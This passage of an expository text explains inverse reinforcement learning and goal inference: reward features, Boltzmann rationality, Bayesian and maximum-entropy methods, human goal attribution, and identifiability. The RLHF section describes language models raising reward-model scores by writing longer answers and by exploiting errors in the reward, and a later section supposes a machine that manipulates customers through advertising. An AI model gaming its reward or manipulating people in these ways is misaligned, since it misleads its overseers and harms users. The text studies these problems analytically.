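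The improvement comes entirely from the engineer's assumptions about the features. If she is unsure whether a feature is good or bad, she can include both the feature and its negative. If she does this for every feature, *v*\* becomes zero and the apprentice goes back to imitating the expert. The bad expert was trying to hit cars, so by his own standard the careful apprentice did much worse than him. It outperformed him only by the engineer's standard, and this time the guarantee depends on her being right about whether the expert likes or dislikes each feature.

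### When a wrong reward does harm

Abbeel and Ng's guarantee assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of the chosen features. If the true reward is close to such a sum, the apprentice's performance suffers only in proportion to the largest error in the approximation. But the features may leave out something important. Abbeel and Ng mention that drivers prefer not to change lanes too often, yet their simulator had no feature for changing lanes, so an apprentice could have matched the expert on all fifteen features while constantly changing lanes.

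The apprentice must also be able to match the expert. Arbital gives the example of a video game in which the human player sometimes collects a star, which the machine cannot learn to do. Collecting stars then distinguishes the human from the machine, so the guessed reward wrongly favours it. Even with no change in its surroundings, the machine may spend the game chasing stars and score very few points, even if it could have scored as highly as the human by other means.

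Even if the apprentice matches the expert perfectly, a change in the surroundings can do harm. Suppose the expert on the three squares only wanted to avoid the left-hand square, and the apprentice guessed rewards of (−0.74, 0.07, 0.67). Someone then rearranges the row so that the old left-hand square lies between the other two, and starts the apprentice on the old middle square. The expert would stay there, pushing against the wall. The apprentice instead crosses the square the expert wants to avoid, because its guessed rewards make the old right-hand square worth reaching. By the expert's standard, it loses 0.9 and gains nothing, although the two did equally well before the change.

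An apprentice that copied "always right" would also have got across, but Arora and Doshi note that even a change in how often moves fail can make a copied policy unusable. The advantage Russell claimed for reward functions, however, depends on the inferred reward being close enough to the expert's in the situations that arise in the new environment. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) establish conditions under which a reward learned from one expert transfers to small changes in how the environment works. For a reward to transfer to any environment, they require at least two experts who share the reward but act in sufficiently different environments.

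Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose the environments in which the expert gives demonstrations. The learner first collects demonstrations in each available environment in turn. Once it has a reasonable estimate of the reward, it collects more in the environments where they would most reduce the remaining uncertainty. In their experiments, it learned an equally transferable reward with up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods they compared it with. They assume that the features are known and that the expert has the same goal in every environment.

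A system can predict an expert well and still infer a badly wrong reward. Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on the hundredth. They point out that a system that infers she enjoys boring tasks will predict her correctly 99 per cent of the time. This mistake would do no harm in an apprentice that only copied her first 99 days, but an assistant that used the inferred reward to plan her next year might find her more boring tasks.

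### Training language models

Engineers now use reward learning to train large language models, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Sun and van der Schaar describe generating text as a Markov decision process without a reward function. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition adds that token to the text. The missing reward function would measure how good the finished answer is.

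The simplest way to train such a model on demonstrations is direct imitation through supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict each token of answers people have written. A newer approach learns a reward from the same demonstrations by training a classifier to distinguish the demonstrator's answers from the model's. The model then receives reward for answers that look like the demonstrator's, much as in Christiano's description of the apprentice.

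Preferences are more common than demonstrations, because people find it easier and cheaper to choose the better of two answers than to write a good one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate reward model learns to give each answer *y* a score *r*(*y*) that fits these choices. The usual assumption is that

probability of preferring *y*₁ to *y*₂ = exp(*r*(*y*₁)) / [ exp(*r*(*y*₁)) + exp(*r*(*y*₂)) ]

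so an answer that scores one point higher should win about 73 per cent of the time. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores. Direct preference optimisation skips the separate reward model and adjusts the language model itself to make the preferred answers relatively more probable. Sun and van der Schaar count both as inverse reinforcement learning, since both infer what people want from their feedback. For mathematics, where a program can often check the answer, developers increasingly reward correct answers directly and have no preferences to infer.

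As in apprenticeship learning, a reward model can be useful without accurately describing what people want. If it only has to pick the best of several answers, it needs to rank them correctly, but the sizes of the scores don't matter. However, Abbeel and Ng's apprentice stops once it matches the expert, whereas reinforcement learning keeps pushing the language model toward higher-scoring answers. Users tend to prefer longer answers, and reward models learn this preference, so a language model can raise its score by writing longer answers.

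Sun and van der Schaar reproduce measurements by Gao and colleagues of the effects of too much training against a reward model. As the language model moves further from its starting point, its scores from that reward model diverge from those given by a separate reference model. Some developers combine several reward models, so that disagreement among them shows where the scores are unreliable. RLHF also usually includes a penalty for moving too far from a reference version of the language model, which limits how far training can exploit errors in the reward.

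## Inferring goals from imperfect behaviour

Suppose the three-square system moves right from the middle square four times and left once. An observer who assumes optimal behaviour has to reject two of her three explanations. A system that wanted the right-hand square would never have moved away from it, and one that wanted to avoid the left-hand square would never have stepped onto it. The remaining explanation, that the system wants nothing, fits any behaviour. Most people would instead say that the system was trying to go right and made a mistake. To reach that conclusion, the observer needs a model of how the system makes mistakes.

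### Boltzmann rationality

The usual model is Boltzmann rationality, the assumption that better actions are exponentially more probable but not certain. The name comes from the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, who used a formula of the same shape for the energies of particles. The probability that the system takes action *a* in state *s* is

P(*a* | *s*) = exp(β*Q*(*s*, *a*)) / Σ exp(β*Q*(*s*, *b*))

*Q*(*s*, *a*) is the expected total discounted reward if the system takes action *a* in state *s* and acts optimally afterwards. The sum runs over every action *b* available in *s*, so the probabilities add up to one. With two options and β set to 1, the formula has the same form as the one used in RLHF for a choice between two answers.

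The parameter β controls how reliably the system chooses the better action. If β is 0, it chooses at random, whatever the rewards. As β grows, its behaviour approaches the optimal behaviour that Ng and Russell assumed. For any β in between, the system often makes mistakes that lose little reward but rarely makes ones that lose a lot. This seems roughly right for people, who often join the slower of two queues but seldom walk into traffic. The formula also assumes that the system will make no mistakes after the present move. That is odd for a system that can make a mistake at any step, but it makes *Q* easy to calculate.

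On the middle square, with β set to 1, the three explanations give these chances of moving right:

| Explanation | Rewards (left, middle, right) | *Q* for moving right | *Q* for moving left | Chance of moving right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| wants right | (0, 0, 1) | 9 | 7.29 | 0.847 |
| avoids left | (−1, 0, 0) | 0 | −0.9 | 0.711 |
| wants nothing | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

A system whose goal is to reach the right-hand square loses 1.71 by going the wrong way, while one whose only goal is to avoid the left-hand square loses 0.9. The second system therefore goes the wrong way more often, even though moving right is best for both.

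### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), used a model of error like this one to avoid having to pick a single reward function. Their method combines prior knowledge with the expert's actions and returns a probability for every candidate. By Bayes' rule,

P(*R* | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | *R*) × P(*R*)

where P(*R*) is the probability that the observer gave to reward function *R* beforehand, and ∝ means "is proportional to".

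Suppose the observer starts with equal probabilities for the three explanations and sees five moves right from the middle square. The chance of five such moves is 0.847⁵, or about 0.435, if the system wants the right-hand square. It is about 0.182 if the system is avoiding the left and 0.031 if it wants nothing. Dividing each by their total gives posterior probabilities of about 0.67, 0.28 and 0.05. The observer can now rank the three explanations, all of which passed the optimality test.

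The prior can change the ranking. If she had thought avoidance three times as probable as either alternative, it would still be ahead after five moves, by 0.54 to 0.43. Two more moves to the right would make "wants right" the most probable.

Her choice of β matters too, and in a less obvious way. The table gives the posterior probabilities of "wants right", "avoids left" and "wants nothing", in that order, from equal priors:

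| β | After five moves right | After four moves right and one left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.40, 0.33, 0.27 | 0.37, 0.33, 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.67, 0.28, 0.05 | 0.43, 0.40, 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.51, 0.48, 0.02 | 0.005, 0.25, 0.74 |

If an observer assumes that the system is very careless, she learns little from anything it does. If she assumes that it is very careful, she can hardly tell the two goals apart after five moves right, because a careful system with either goal would nearly always go right. If it then moves left once, she concludes that it probably wants nothing. The middle value of β separates the goals best because the frequency of mistakes then indicates how much is at stake.

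The observer cannot determine β and the size of the rewards separately from behaviour alone, because the formula uses only their product. If she doubles the reward for the right-hand square to 2 and halves β to 0.5, every probability stays the same. A system that wants something mildly and chooses carefully will therefore behave the same way as one that wants it strongly and chooses carelessly. She can set one of the two values by convention, but then she can't infer from the result how strongly the system wants something.

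Boltzmann rationality also covers only random mistakes. If Stich's boy at the lemonade stand always miscounted in the same way, he would have a systematic bias, which is much harder to distinguish from a strange goal.

### A hundred thousand miles of taxi journeys

Abbeel and Ng's apprentice matched the expert's feature expectations, but many different policies can do that. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a way to choose among them. Of all the probability distributions over paths that match the expert's feature totals, their method selects the one with the greatest entropy, meaning the one that commits itself least to any particular path. When actions have certain outcomes, this distribution is

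P(path) = exp(θ·*f*) / *Z*

Here *f* lists how much of each feature the path accumulates, θ holds the reward weights, and *Z* is the sum of the same exponential over all possible paths. This is Boltzmann rationality applied to whole paths instead of single actions. Paths with equal reward are equally probable, and a path's probability increases exponentially with its reward. There is no β because scaling θ has the same effect.

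The two formulas can give the same route different probabilities. Suppose there are three equally good routes from A to B. Two share their first stretch of road and then divide, while the third is separate from the start. A driver who follows the action formula at each junction takes the separate route half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. The path formula gives each route a probability of one third. Ziebart and colleagues point out that the best policy may not be the most probable one under the action formula, because it gives routes extra probability just for having few turnings.

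The algorithm starts with a guess at the weights and calculates how often a driver with those weights would use each road. It compares the resulting feature totals with those of the real drivers. If the real drivers cover more miles of motorway than the guess predicts, it raises the weight on motorways. It repeats these steps until the totals agree. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee then applies to a driver who follows the learned distribution.

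Ziebart and colleagues tried the method on GPS records from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered over 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. They represented the road network as a Markov decision process with more than 300,000 road segments as its states. They described each route with 22 features covering its road types, speeds, numbers of lanes and turns. After discarding short, circular and noisy trips, they trained the model on a fifth of the rest and tested it on the other 7,403. They gave the model the start and destination of each test trip, and it predicted the route.

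| Method | Average share of the route predicted | Trips with at least 90 per cent of the route predicted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Boltzmann choice at each junction | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| maximum entropy over paths | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Maximum margin planning looks for weights that make the demonstrated route better than the alternatives by a clear margin. The maximum-entropy method was significantly better than the others, but most of its success did not depend on learned weights. Someone who assumed only that taxi drivers want to arrive quickly would have predicted 72 per cent of the average route.

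In a companion paper, *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) used the taxi data to infer a driver's destination from the first part of a journey. This is closer to what people usually mean by inferring a goal. The reward weights are harder to interpret as a driver's goals, because the researchers fitted one set to all 25 drivers. The weights predict the routes well but may not describe what any one driver cares about. The destination raises a different problem, because it was usually the passenger who wanted to go there.

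### How people infer goals from movement

Psychologists have used the same mathematics to describe how people attribute goals to one another. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, the cognitive scientists Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) proposed that an observer has a model of how a rational agent plans and inverts it with Bayes' rule to infer the agent's goal from its actions. The agent in their model is Boltzmann-rational and incurs a penalty for each step until it reaches its goal. They present their account as a precise version of ideas such as Dennett's intentional stance.

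They begin with a woman who is walking down the street when she suddenly stops, turns and runs the other way. She may be erratic, she may have changed her mind, or she may have just posted a letter and set off for somewhere else. Each possibility corresponds to a model of what observers expect:

- fixed goal: the agent pursues one goal throughout, and any detour is noise;
- changing goal: the agent may switch to a new goal along the way;
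- subgoal: the agent may visit one place on its way to a final goal.

A fourth model, the heuristic, hardly considers planning. It assumes that the agent is probably after whatever it has most recently moved towards.

In the first experiment, 16 people watched a small circle move around a grid of 17 by 9 squares containing three possible goals, A, B and C. A wall stood in the way, sometimes with a gap in it. The researchers told participants they were watching intelligent aliens, each heading for a goal. Each of the 99 animations paused partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was.

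When the circle went around a wall that had a gap, participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B, even at a point where the latest moves fitted both equally well. Going through the gap would have been a quicker way to reach B, so the detour was evidence for A. The heuristic did not reflect this because it left out the earlier part of the path. When the circle then turned towards B, participants immediately switched to B. The changing-goal model's estimates also switched, while the fixed-goal model still gave A the higher probability.

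The second experiment showed 16 people the longest version of each path and asked what goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. The third asked 23 people to predict a path from a new starting place after they had seen up to four earlier journeys. The table gives the average correlation between each model's predictions and people's judgements, where 1 would be a perfect match:

| Model | Goal during the journey | Goal in retrospect | Future path |
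| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| changing goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| heuristic | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The third experiment addressed the problem that an observer can explain any path by adding enough subgoals, as with the snake on the grid. An observer using Bayes' rule is less likely to do this if she gives complicated goals lower prior probabilities. Someone who wanders slightly on the way home probably just wants to get home. But if she goes well out of her way to pass the same shop, whether she sets out from work or from the doctor's, she probably means to visit it. Participants likewise expected the alien to repeat a detour that no obstacle explained, especially when the detour was long or appeared in several journeys.

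These correlations are impressive, but those in the first column only weakly favour inverse planning over the heuristic. The difference between 0.97 and 0.96 was statistically significant, but it came mainly from a small set of trials with a gap in the wall. No single model fit best in all three experiments. Baker and colleagues suggest that people choose the kind of goal that best suits what they are watching, which is plausible but was only a hypothesis. The best-fitting value of β also varied, from 0.5 for the best model in the second experiment to 5 in the third, so the researchers were partly fitting how careful people thought the aliens were. Since the instructions described the circle as an alien, participants didn't have to decide whether it was an agent or a device.

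### Inferring beliefs and desires together

The 2009 models assume that the agent can see everything, so its beliefs always match its surroundings. Baker, Jara-Ettinger, Saxe and Tenenbaum dropped this assumption in a 2017 study. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) describes the study's 78 animations, in which a student crosses a campus to choose a food truck for lunch. The trucks can move, and from some places the student cannot see them all. Participants had to infer what the student believed about the trucks and which food the student wanted.

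A later task based on this line of work shows why the two inferences have to be made together. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) describe someone choosing among a Chinese, a Mexican and a Japanese restaurant. She starts near the Chinese one, walks through two more rooms, then turns back and eats Chinese food. She could not see whether the Japanese restaurant was open until she reached the third room. If it was closed, she probably wanted Japanese food most, although she never ate any. If it was open, the same walk suggests she had no strong preference. An observer who recorded only her movements could not tell these cases apart.

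The mathematics changes very little. The observer assigns a probability to each combination of beliefs and desires, rather than to each goal, and calculates how probable the actions would be for an approximately rational agent with that combination. But the number of combinations grows quickly, and until recently researchers had to list them by hand for each new task.

### Whether the inferred goals exist

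The experiments support the claim that people infer goals as if by this calculation, but a high correlation between its results and people's judgements is no evidence that the inferred goals exist. The aliens in the 2009 study were circles. The researchers chose a destination for each one and drew a path to it, so the only goals were in the researchers' plans. Even an interpretivist would hesitate to credit such a circle with a goal, because it would have carried on along the same path if someone had moved the wall halfway through the recorded animation. Baker and colleagues also cite work in which adults described moving shapes in mental terms even after researchers had told them not to.

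The "as if" in the first claim also matters because two different procedures can give nearly the same answers, as the heuristic's score of 0.96 shows. A good fit therefore does not establish that people's brains multiply probabilities. Dennett made a similar point about the language of thought.

### Inverse planning with language models

Researchers can use large language models to avoid writing out every possible goal by hand. Gelpí and colleagues used one to propose hypotheses about a person's preferences and to estimate how probable each action would be under each hypothesis. They then applied Bayes' rule using ordinary arithmetic. In the restaurant task, every method used the same 20 hypotheses, which the language model GPT-4o had written. When the Japanese restaurant was closed, the combined method assigned a 48.4 per cent probability to the hypothesis that the person liked Japanese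 food best, then Chinese, then Mexican. When GPT-4o answered directly, it gave that hypothesis 1.2 per cent, and prompting it to reason step by step raised this to only 11.9 per cent. When the restaurant was open, the combined method's figure fell to 0.3 per cent, as it should have.

Ying and colleagues instead used a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to turn instructions and pictures into a formal description of the environment and the agent, and a separate program to do the Boltzmann-rational inverse planning. On the food-truck animations, the method's answers correlated with people's at 0.80 for beliefs and 0.75 for desires. The correlations for OpenAI's o3, a much larger model that answered unaided, were 0.52 and 0.45. The most informative comparison is with Gemini doing the final inference itself from the same formal description, because only that step differed. In that version, the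 correlations dropped to 0.03 and 0.19.

In one of their mazes, changing the rules changes the goal people infer from the same movements. A player looking for one of four gems walks towards a blue key on the right. If each key opens only one door, people think she is probably after gem B, since she would have taken nearer keys on the left for any of the others. If a key can open several doors, she could also use the blue key to reach gem A, and people judge A and B about equally likely. The inverse-planning method made this adjustment, while the unaided language models still chose B.

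On four of the five versions of the maze task, o3 did about as well as the method. The method's correlations with human answers across the five versions were between 0.74 and 0.79, about as high as those between one half of the human participants and the other. Developers have since replaced all these language models with stronger ones, so the method's advantage elsewhere may not have lasted. Both methods also depend on tidy descriptions of what the agent can do, and Ying and colleagues' version works only in environments with discrete states. Ying and colleagues measured success by similarity to human answers because, they said, this kind of reasoning has no "ground-truth" answer.

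### Predicting people as programs

Perhaps an observer often needs no goals. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, point out that a driver who sees someone step onto a crossing does not have to work out where that person is going. The driver can apply a familiar routine, such as waiting for the green light and then walking. Their method, ROTE, therefore looks for a short computer program that would produce the behaviour:

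1. A language model reads a record of what the system observed and did, and writes up to 30 candidate programs in Python.
2. The method assumes that a system running a given program takes the action the program specifies with probability 1 − ε, and spreads the small remainder ε equally over all other actions.
3. Bayes' rule gives each program a weight, based on how well it fits the record and how probable the language model considered it.
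4. The programs vote on the next action according to their weights.

The method uses Bayes' rule, as inverse planning does, but its model of error is cruder. It treats all mistakes as equally likely, whereas under Boltzmann rationality a mistake is less likely the more reward it loses. A program has no rewards from which to calculate that loss.

Jha and colleagues tested ROTE on a grid where agents patrolled or moved coloured blocks according to ten hand-written programs. They also asked ten people to act out the same ten behaviours without seeing the code. A third test used a household simulator in which language models controlled a robot doing chores. The main goal-based rival was AutoToM, which has a language model propose beliefs and goals and then applies inverse planning. The table gives the percentage of actions that each method predicted correctly, using its best version and language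 model:

| Behaviour to predict | ROTE | AutoToM | Language model alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| hand-written programs | 52 | 20 | 34 |
| people acting out the behaviours | 33 | 16 | 18 |
| household robot | 54 | 5 | 33 |

ROTE beat AutoToM by a wide margin, but this is weak evidence against goal attribution in general. Random guessing would be right about 17 per cent of the time among the six possible actions on the grid, and about 5 per cent among the robot's 19, so AutoToM did little or no better than chance. With two of the three language models, it scored zero on every test. If it had only attributed the wrong goals, it should occasionally have guessed right, so it may have failed to produce usable predictions at all. The first two tests also favoured ROTE, since the behaviour came from programs or from people imitating programs.

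The transfer test is harder to dismiss. Jha and colleagues gave ROTE 20 steps of an agent's behaviour in one environment, then used the programs it inferred, unchanged, to predict the agent's behaviour in another. ROTE was less accurate there than in the original environment but still more accurate than every rival method. A program such as "follow the wall anticlockwise" can therefore have the advantage that Russell claimed for reward functions too. Once ROTE has a program, it can make many predictions quickly, without calling a language model again at each step.

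An observer who uses ROTE is closer to the design stance than to the intentional stance, although she works out the design from behaviour without inspecting the mechanism. Jha and colleagues suggest that predicting the states and rules that govern someone's decisions still amounts to inferring beliefs, if a belief is a disposition to act. Someone who thinks that beliefs are particular inner states would disagree, since many differently organised programs could produce the same actions.

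ROTE predicted people's next moves about as accurately, on average, as human predictors did. It was better at predicting repetitive routines, such as moving up until blocked and then down, but human predictors were much better when the person was trying to achieve something, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. A program can also describe that kind of behaviour, but it may have to contain a planner. One of the ten hand-written programs finds the shortest path to a blue block, picks the block up and then looks for the shortest path to another, so an observer who recovered that program would also have recovered a goal.

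## Why behaviour alone does not determine a goal

Watching a system for longer can improve an estimate of its goal, but only up to a point. Some reward functions produce exactly the same behaviour, so further observation cannot distinguish them. Researchers call this an identifiability problem. A reward function is identifiable if the data could, in principle, single it out.

How much this ambiguity matters depends on what the inferred reward function is used for. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) compares the ambiguity in the data with the ambiguity that a particular use can tolerate. If all the reward functions that fit the data give the same result in that use, it makes no difference which of them is true. Someone who only wants to predict what the three-square system will do on its present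 squares can tolerate much more ambiguity than someone who wants to predict what it will do after a builder has rearranged them. Someone who wants to help the system achieve its goal may need to know even more.

### Rewards that make no difference to behaviour

Shifting all the rewards by the same amount or changing their scale, as with (−1, −1, 1) and (0, 0, 1), does not change which policies are best. A less obvious change also leaves the best policies the same. Suppose the system wants the right-hand square, and the observer adds a bonus of 2 for each step it spends on the middle square and a penalty of 1.8 for each move that ends there. The system receives the bonus one step after it incurs the penalty, so with a discount factor of 0.9 the bonus is worth 1.8 at the time of the penalty. The two cancel, and the system behaves as before.

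This is an example of potential shaping. The observer gives each state *s* any number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and changes the reward for passing from *s* to the next state *s*′ to

*R*′(*s*, *s*′) = *R*(*s*) + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

In the example, Φ is −2 on the middle square and 0 elsewhere. Over a whole journey the added terms cancel in pairs, except for −Φ(*s*₀), which depends only on where the system starts. Every policy therefore gains or loses the same amount. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment.

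Shaping can change how an observer describes a goal. If she uses the value of each square as its potential (8.1, 9 and 10), the reward for every move to the right becomes 0. The reward for moving left becomes −0.81 from the left-hand square, −1.71 from the middle and −0.9 from the right. She would describe this system as one that dislikes moving left and doesn't care where it is. Most people would call that a different goal from wanting the right-hand square, but the two lead to the same behaviour. This is similar to Davidson's comparison with the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature.

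Skalse and Abate prove that if a system is Boltzmann-rational with a known β, perfect knowledge of its policy determines its reward function up to shaping and changes that leave the expected reward of every action the same. An observer can then rank all policies correctly in that environment. She learns much less from optimal behaviour, because it shows which action is best but usually not how the others compare.

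These results hold only while the environment and the discount factor stay the same. Suppose the observer has inferred the version with the bonus and the toll, and uses it to predict the behaviour of a less patient system with the same goal and a discount factor of 0.5. The bonus is now worth only 1 when the system pays the toll, so crossing the middle square costs 0.8, and the reward on the right is worth 0.5. She will predict that a system starting on the left stays there, but it will cross.

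Skalse and Abate show that even a tiny change in the discount factor or the transitions removes the guarantee. On the original squares, for example, the system can never jump directly from the left-hand square to the right-hand one, so the reward for that jump could be 1,000 or −1,000 without affecting its behaviour. If a rebuilt row made the jump possible, even rarely, that reward could dominate the predictions. An observer can avoid this worst case by assuming that unseen moves have no enormous rewards, but she has not learned that from the system's behaviour.

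### Separating goals by changing the environment

Wanting the right-hand square and avoiding the left-hand one are different goals that happen to recommend the same moves on the original squares. An observer can separate them with an experiment. She gives the system a third action, staying where it is, and makes the middle square slippery, so that a move to the right from there lands on the left-hand square half the time. The table gives the expected total reward for each action on the middle square, assuming the system acts optimally afterwards:

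| Goal | Move right | Stay | Move left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| wants right (0, 0, 1) | 7.56 | 6.81 | 6.13 |
| avoids left (−1, 0, 0) | −0.45 | 0 | −0.90 |

A system that wants to reach the right-hand square should try moving right, because if it slips it can come back and try again, while staying only delays the attempt. A system that wants to avoid the left-hand square should stay, because moving right gives it an even chance of landing on the one square it dislikes.

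If the system always takes the best action, a single move shows which of the two goals it has. If it is Boltzmann-rational with β set to 1, five moves to the right favour "wants right" over "avoids left" by about 23 to 1, compared with only 2.4 to 1 for five such moves on the original squares. But the circuit that always issues the command "right" would also move right, so this experiment can't show that the system has either goal. To test for the circuit, the observer could swap the controls and see whether the system adjusts.

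Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out when such changes are enough to identify the reward function. They assume that the system gives up some reward to keep its choices varied, which leads to behaviour much like Boltzmann rationality. If there are two actions on each of three squares, each with its own reward, the observer has six numbers to find. The policy gives her only three, the probability of moving right from each square. Cao and colleagues prove that the three missing numbers correspond to the values of the squares. For any values she assigns to the squares, exactly one reward function produces both those values and the observed behaviour, so she cannot tell whether an action is rewarding in itself or leads somewhere good.

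Observing the system in a second environment can supply the missing information. Suppose the observer watches it act under two discount factors, or under sufficiently different transitions, and assumes that its reward function is the same in both cases. Then at most one reward function fits what she sees, up to an added constant. If none fits, one of her assumptions was wrong. For example, the system's goal may have changed along with its surroundings.

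The slippery square does not meet their condition for "sufficiently different", even though it separates the two goals. A bonus for being on the middle square and a penalty on the actions that lead there would still cancel, because those actions are the same in both environments. Changing the discount factor does meet the condition on these squares. The theorem also assumes that rewards depend only on the square and the action. If they can depend on where a move lands, shaping remains possible however many environments the observer tries with the same discount factor.

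All these results also assume that the observer knows how the system turns its goal into behaviour. Skalse and Abate asked what happens if she is wrong about this. If she assumes Boltzmann rationality, she can have the wrong β and still rank every policy correctly, but no other mistake about the planner is safe in this way. If she only needs to find the best policy, she can be wrong about the pattern of the system's errors, as long as its most frequent action in each state is still the best one. If she assumes optimal behaviour, they found no misspecification that she can safely ignore. Even a small mistake about the discount factor or the transitions can cause very large errors in the inferred reward.

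### When the planner is unknown

A planner is the assumed procedure, rational or not, that turns a reward function into a policy. So far the observer has assumed a planner and inferred the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens if she has to infer both. They assume she knows exactly what the system does in every state, so she can predict all its actions and would learn nothing more by watching.

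A planner and a reward function are compatible with the system if the planner, given that reward function, produces the system's policy. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every reward function is compatible with every policy, given a suitable planner. Their proof, which they call trivial, uses a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the policy in question. They call pairs like this degenerate. For the three-square system, the compatible pairs include these:

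| Planner | Rewards | In words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| takes the best action | (0, 0, 1) | wants the right-hand square and gets it |
| takes the worst action | (0, 0, −1) | wants to avoid the right-hand square and always fails |
| moves right regardless | any | has a goal that makes no difference, or no goal |
| takes the action that pays most immediately | 1 for moving right, 0 for moving left | likes moving right for its own sake |

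The experiment with the slippery square cannot separate the first two pairs, because a system that always takes the worst action for (0, 0, −1) behaves the same in every environment as one that always takes the best action for (0, 0, 1). An experiment could rule out the simple circuit, for instance by showing that the system adjusts when its controls are swapped. But the observer could then propose a more elaborate planner that ignores the reward and issues the commands she has just seen.

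The difference between the pairs doesn't matter to someone who only wants to predict the system, but a person who wants to help it has to decide whether to carry it to the right-hand square or take it away from there. If she thinks the two opposite reward functions are equally probable, her expected reward is zero whatever she does. Nor can she fully protect herself by choosing a cautious policy. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 2017 result by Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever policy she follows, her loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible loss.

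They also describe a higher-stakes case, in which a machine manipulates people through advertising and then concludes from their purchases that they really like the products. In one compatible pair, the customers are rational and now want the products, while in another they want what they always wanted and the adverts have overridden their judgement. Both pairs fit everything the customers do, because a policy covers what people do when manipulated as well as what they do otherwise.

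### Whether simplicity can choose

Scientists often face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer a simple one. This preference is known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both. Their argument has five steps:

1. A short program can apply any compatible planner to its reward function and obtain the policy. No compatible pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
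2. A short program can also turn the policy into a degenerate pair, for example by adding an instruction to follow the policy whatever the rewards are.
3. Degenerate pairs are therefore about as simple as any compatible pair can be.
4. Reversing both the planner and the reward takes only a minus sign in front of each, so every pair is about as simple as its opposite.
5. A pair that matches people's judgements about what someone wants, and how rational she is, contains information that her policy doesn't. It is therefore more complex than the degenerate pairs.

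The first four steps are convincing if the programming language can express these operations briefly, as ordinary languages can. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that someone could design a language in which the right pair has the shortest possible name, but they exclude such languages as unreasonable. This seems fair, but hypotheses that are "about as simple" as each other can still differ greatly in probability. Under the usual formal version of Occam's razor, each extra bit of program length halves a hypothesis's prior probability, so a difference of ten bits, which is tiny for a program that describes a person, makes one hypothesis about a thousand times as probable as the other. The argument therefore gives no reason to expect simplicity to favour the right pair, but it does not prove that simplicity would be neutral.

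The claim that the right pair is at a disadvantage appears only in the fifth step, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture. They point out that human biases are very detailed. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair would have to include the strength of every such bias. People also disagree about what counts as rational, both between cultures and within them, and sometimes change their minds after hearing an argument. If two observers can know everything a person does and still describe her rationality differently, their descriptions must contain something that is not in her behaviour.

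This is good evidence that people's judgements about rationality are complicated. It is weaker evidence about the person's own goals, if those depend on how her brain works and not on what observers would say. Suppose that the shortest program for reproducing her behaviour works by planning towards certain outcomes. A planner that "ignores" the reward would then contain this whole calculation, including the outcomes. A realist who found such a program in her head would say that she had those goals, whichever part of the program was labelled "reward". Armstrong and Mindermann could reply that the shortest program might not divide recognisably into goals and planning. Nobody has settled this for human beings, and both sides are guessing what such a program would look like.

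Other measures of simplicity do not obviously help. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the problem remains even if the measure counts a program's running time as well as its length. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the standard degenerate pairs, but they expect other bad pairs could meet this requirement.

### When beliefs are unknown too

The observer has also assumed that the system is right about its surroundings. If she drops that assumption too, she can explain the three-square system's behaviour by saying that it wants the left-hand square but mistakes each end of the row for the other.

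McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) study this freedom in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, using a framework inspired by Dennett. In it, an observer knows how a system would respond to any sequence of inputs. The observer attributes to the system a belief about what environment it is in, and an event that counts as success there. The attribution is permissible if the system's behaviour gives it the best possible chance of succeeding at least once in that environment. The attributed environment need not resemble the real one.

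McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* that a system's behaviour is the *only* optimal behaviour for some combination of goal and believed environment if and only if the system is deterministic, meaning that it never chooses at random. They imagine an environment that offers a 3 in 4 chance of success at every step, as long as the system has kept to its actual behaviour. After any other action, success becomes permanently impossible. A system that never departs from that behaviour is certain to succeed eventually. One that departs at the first step has a 1 in 4 chance of never succeeding, and one that departs at the third step has a 1 in 64 chance.

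For the three-square system, this means attributing the belief that a single step to the left would be disastrous. An observer who can choose the system's beliefs can even interpret the circular policy, which only equal rewards could otherwise explain, as the best way to pursue some goal.

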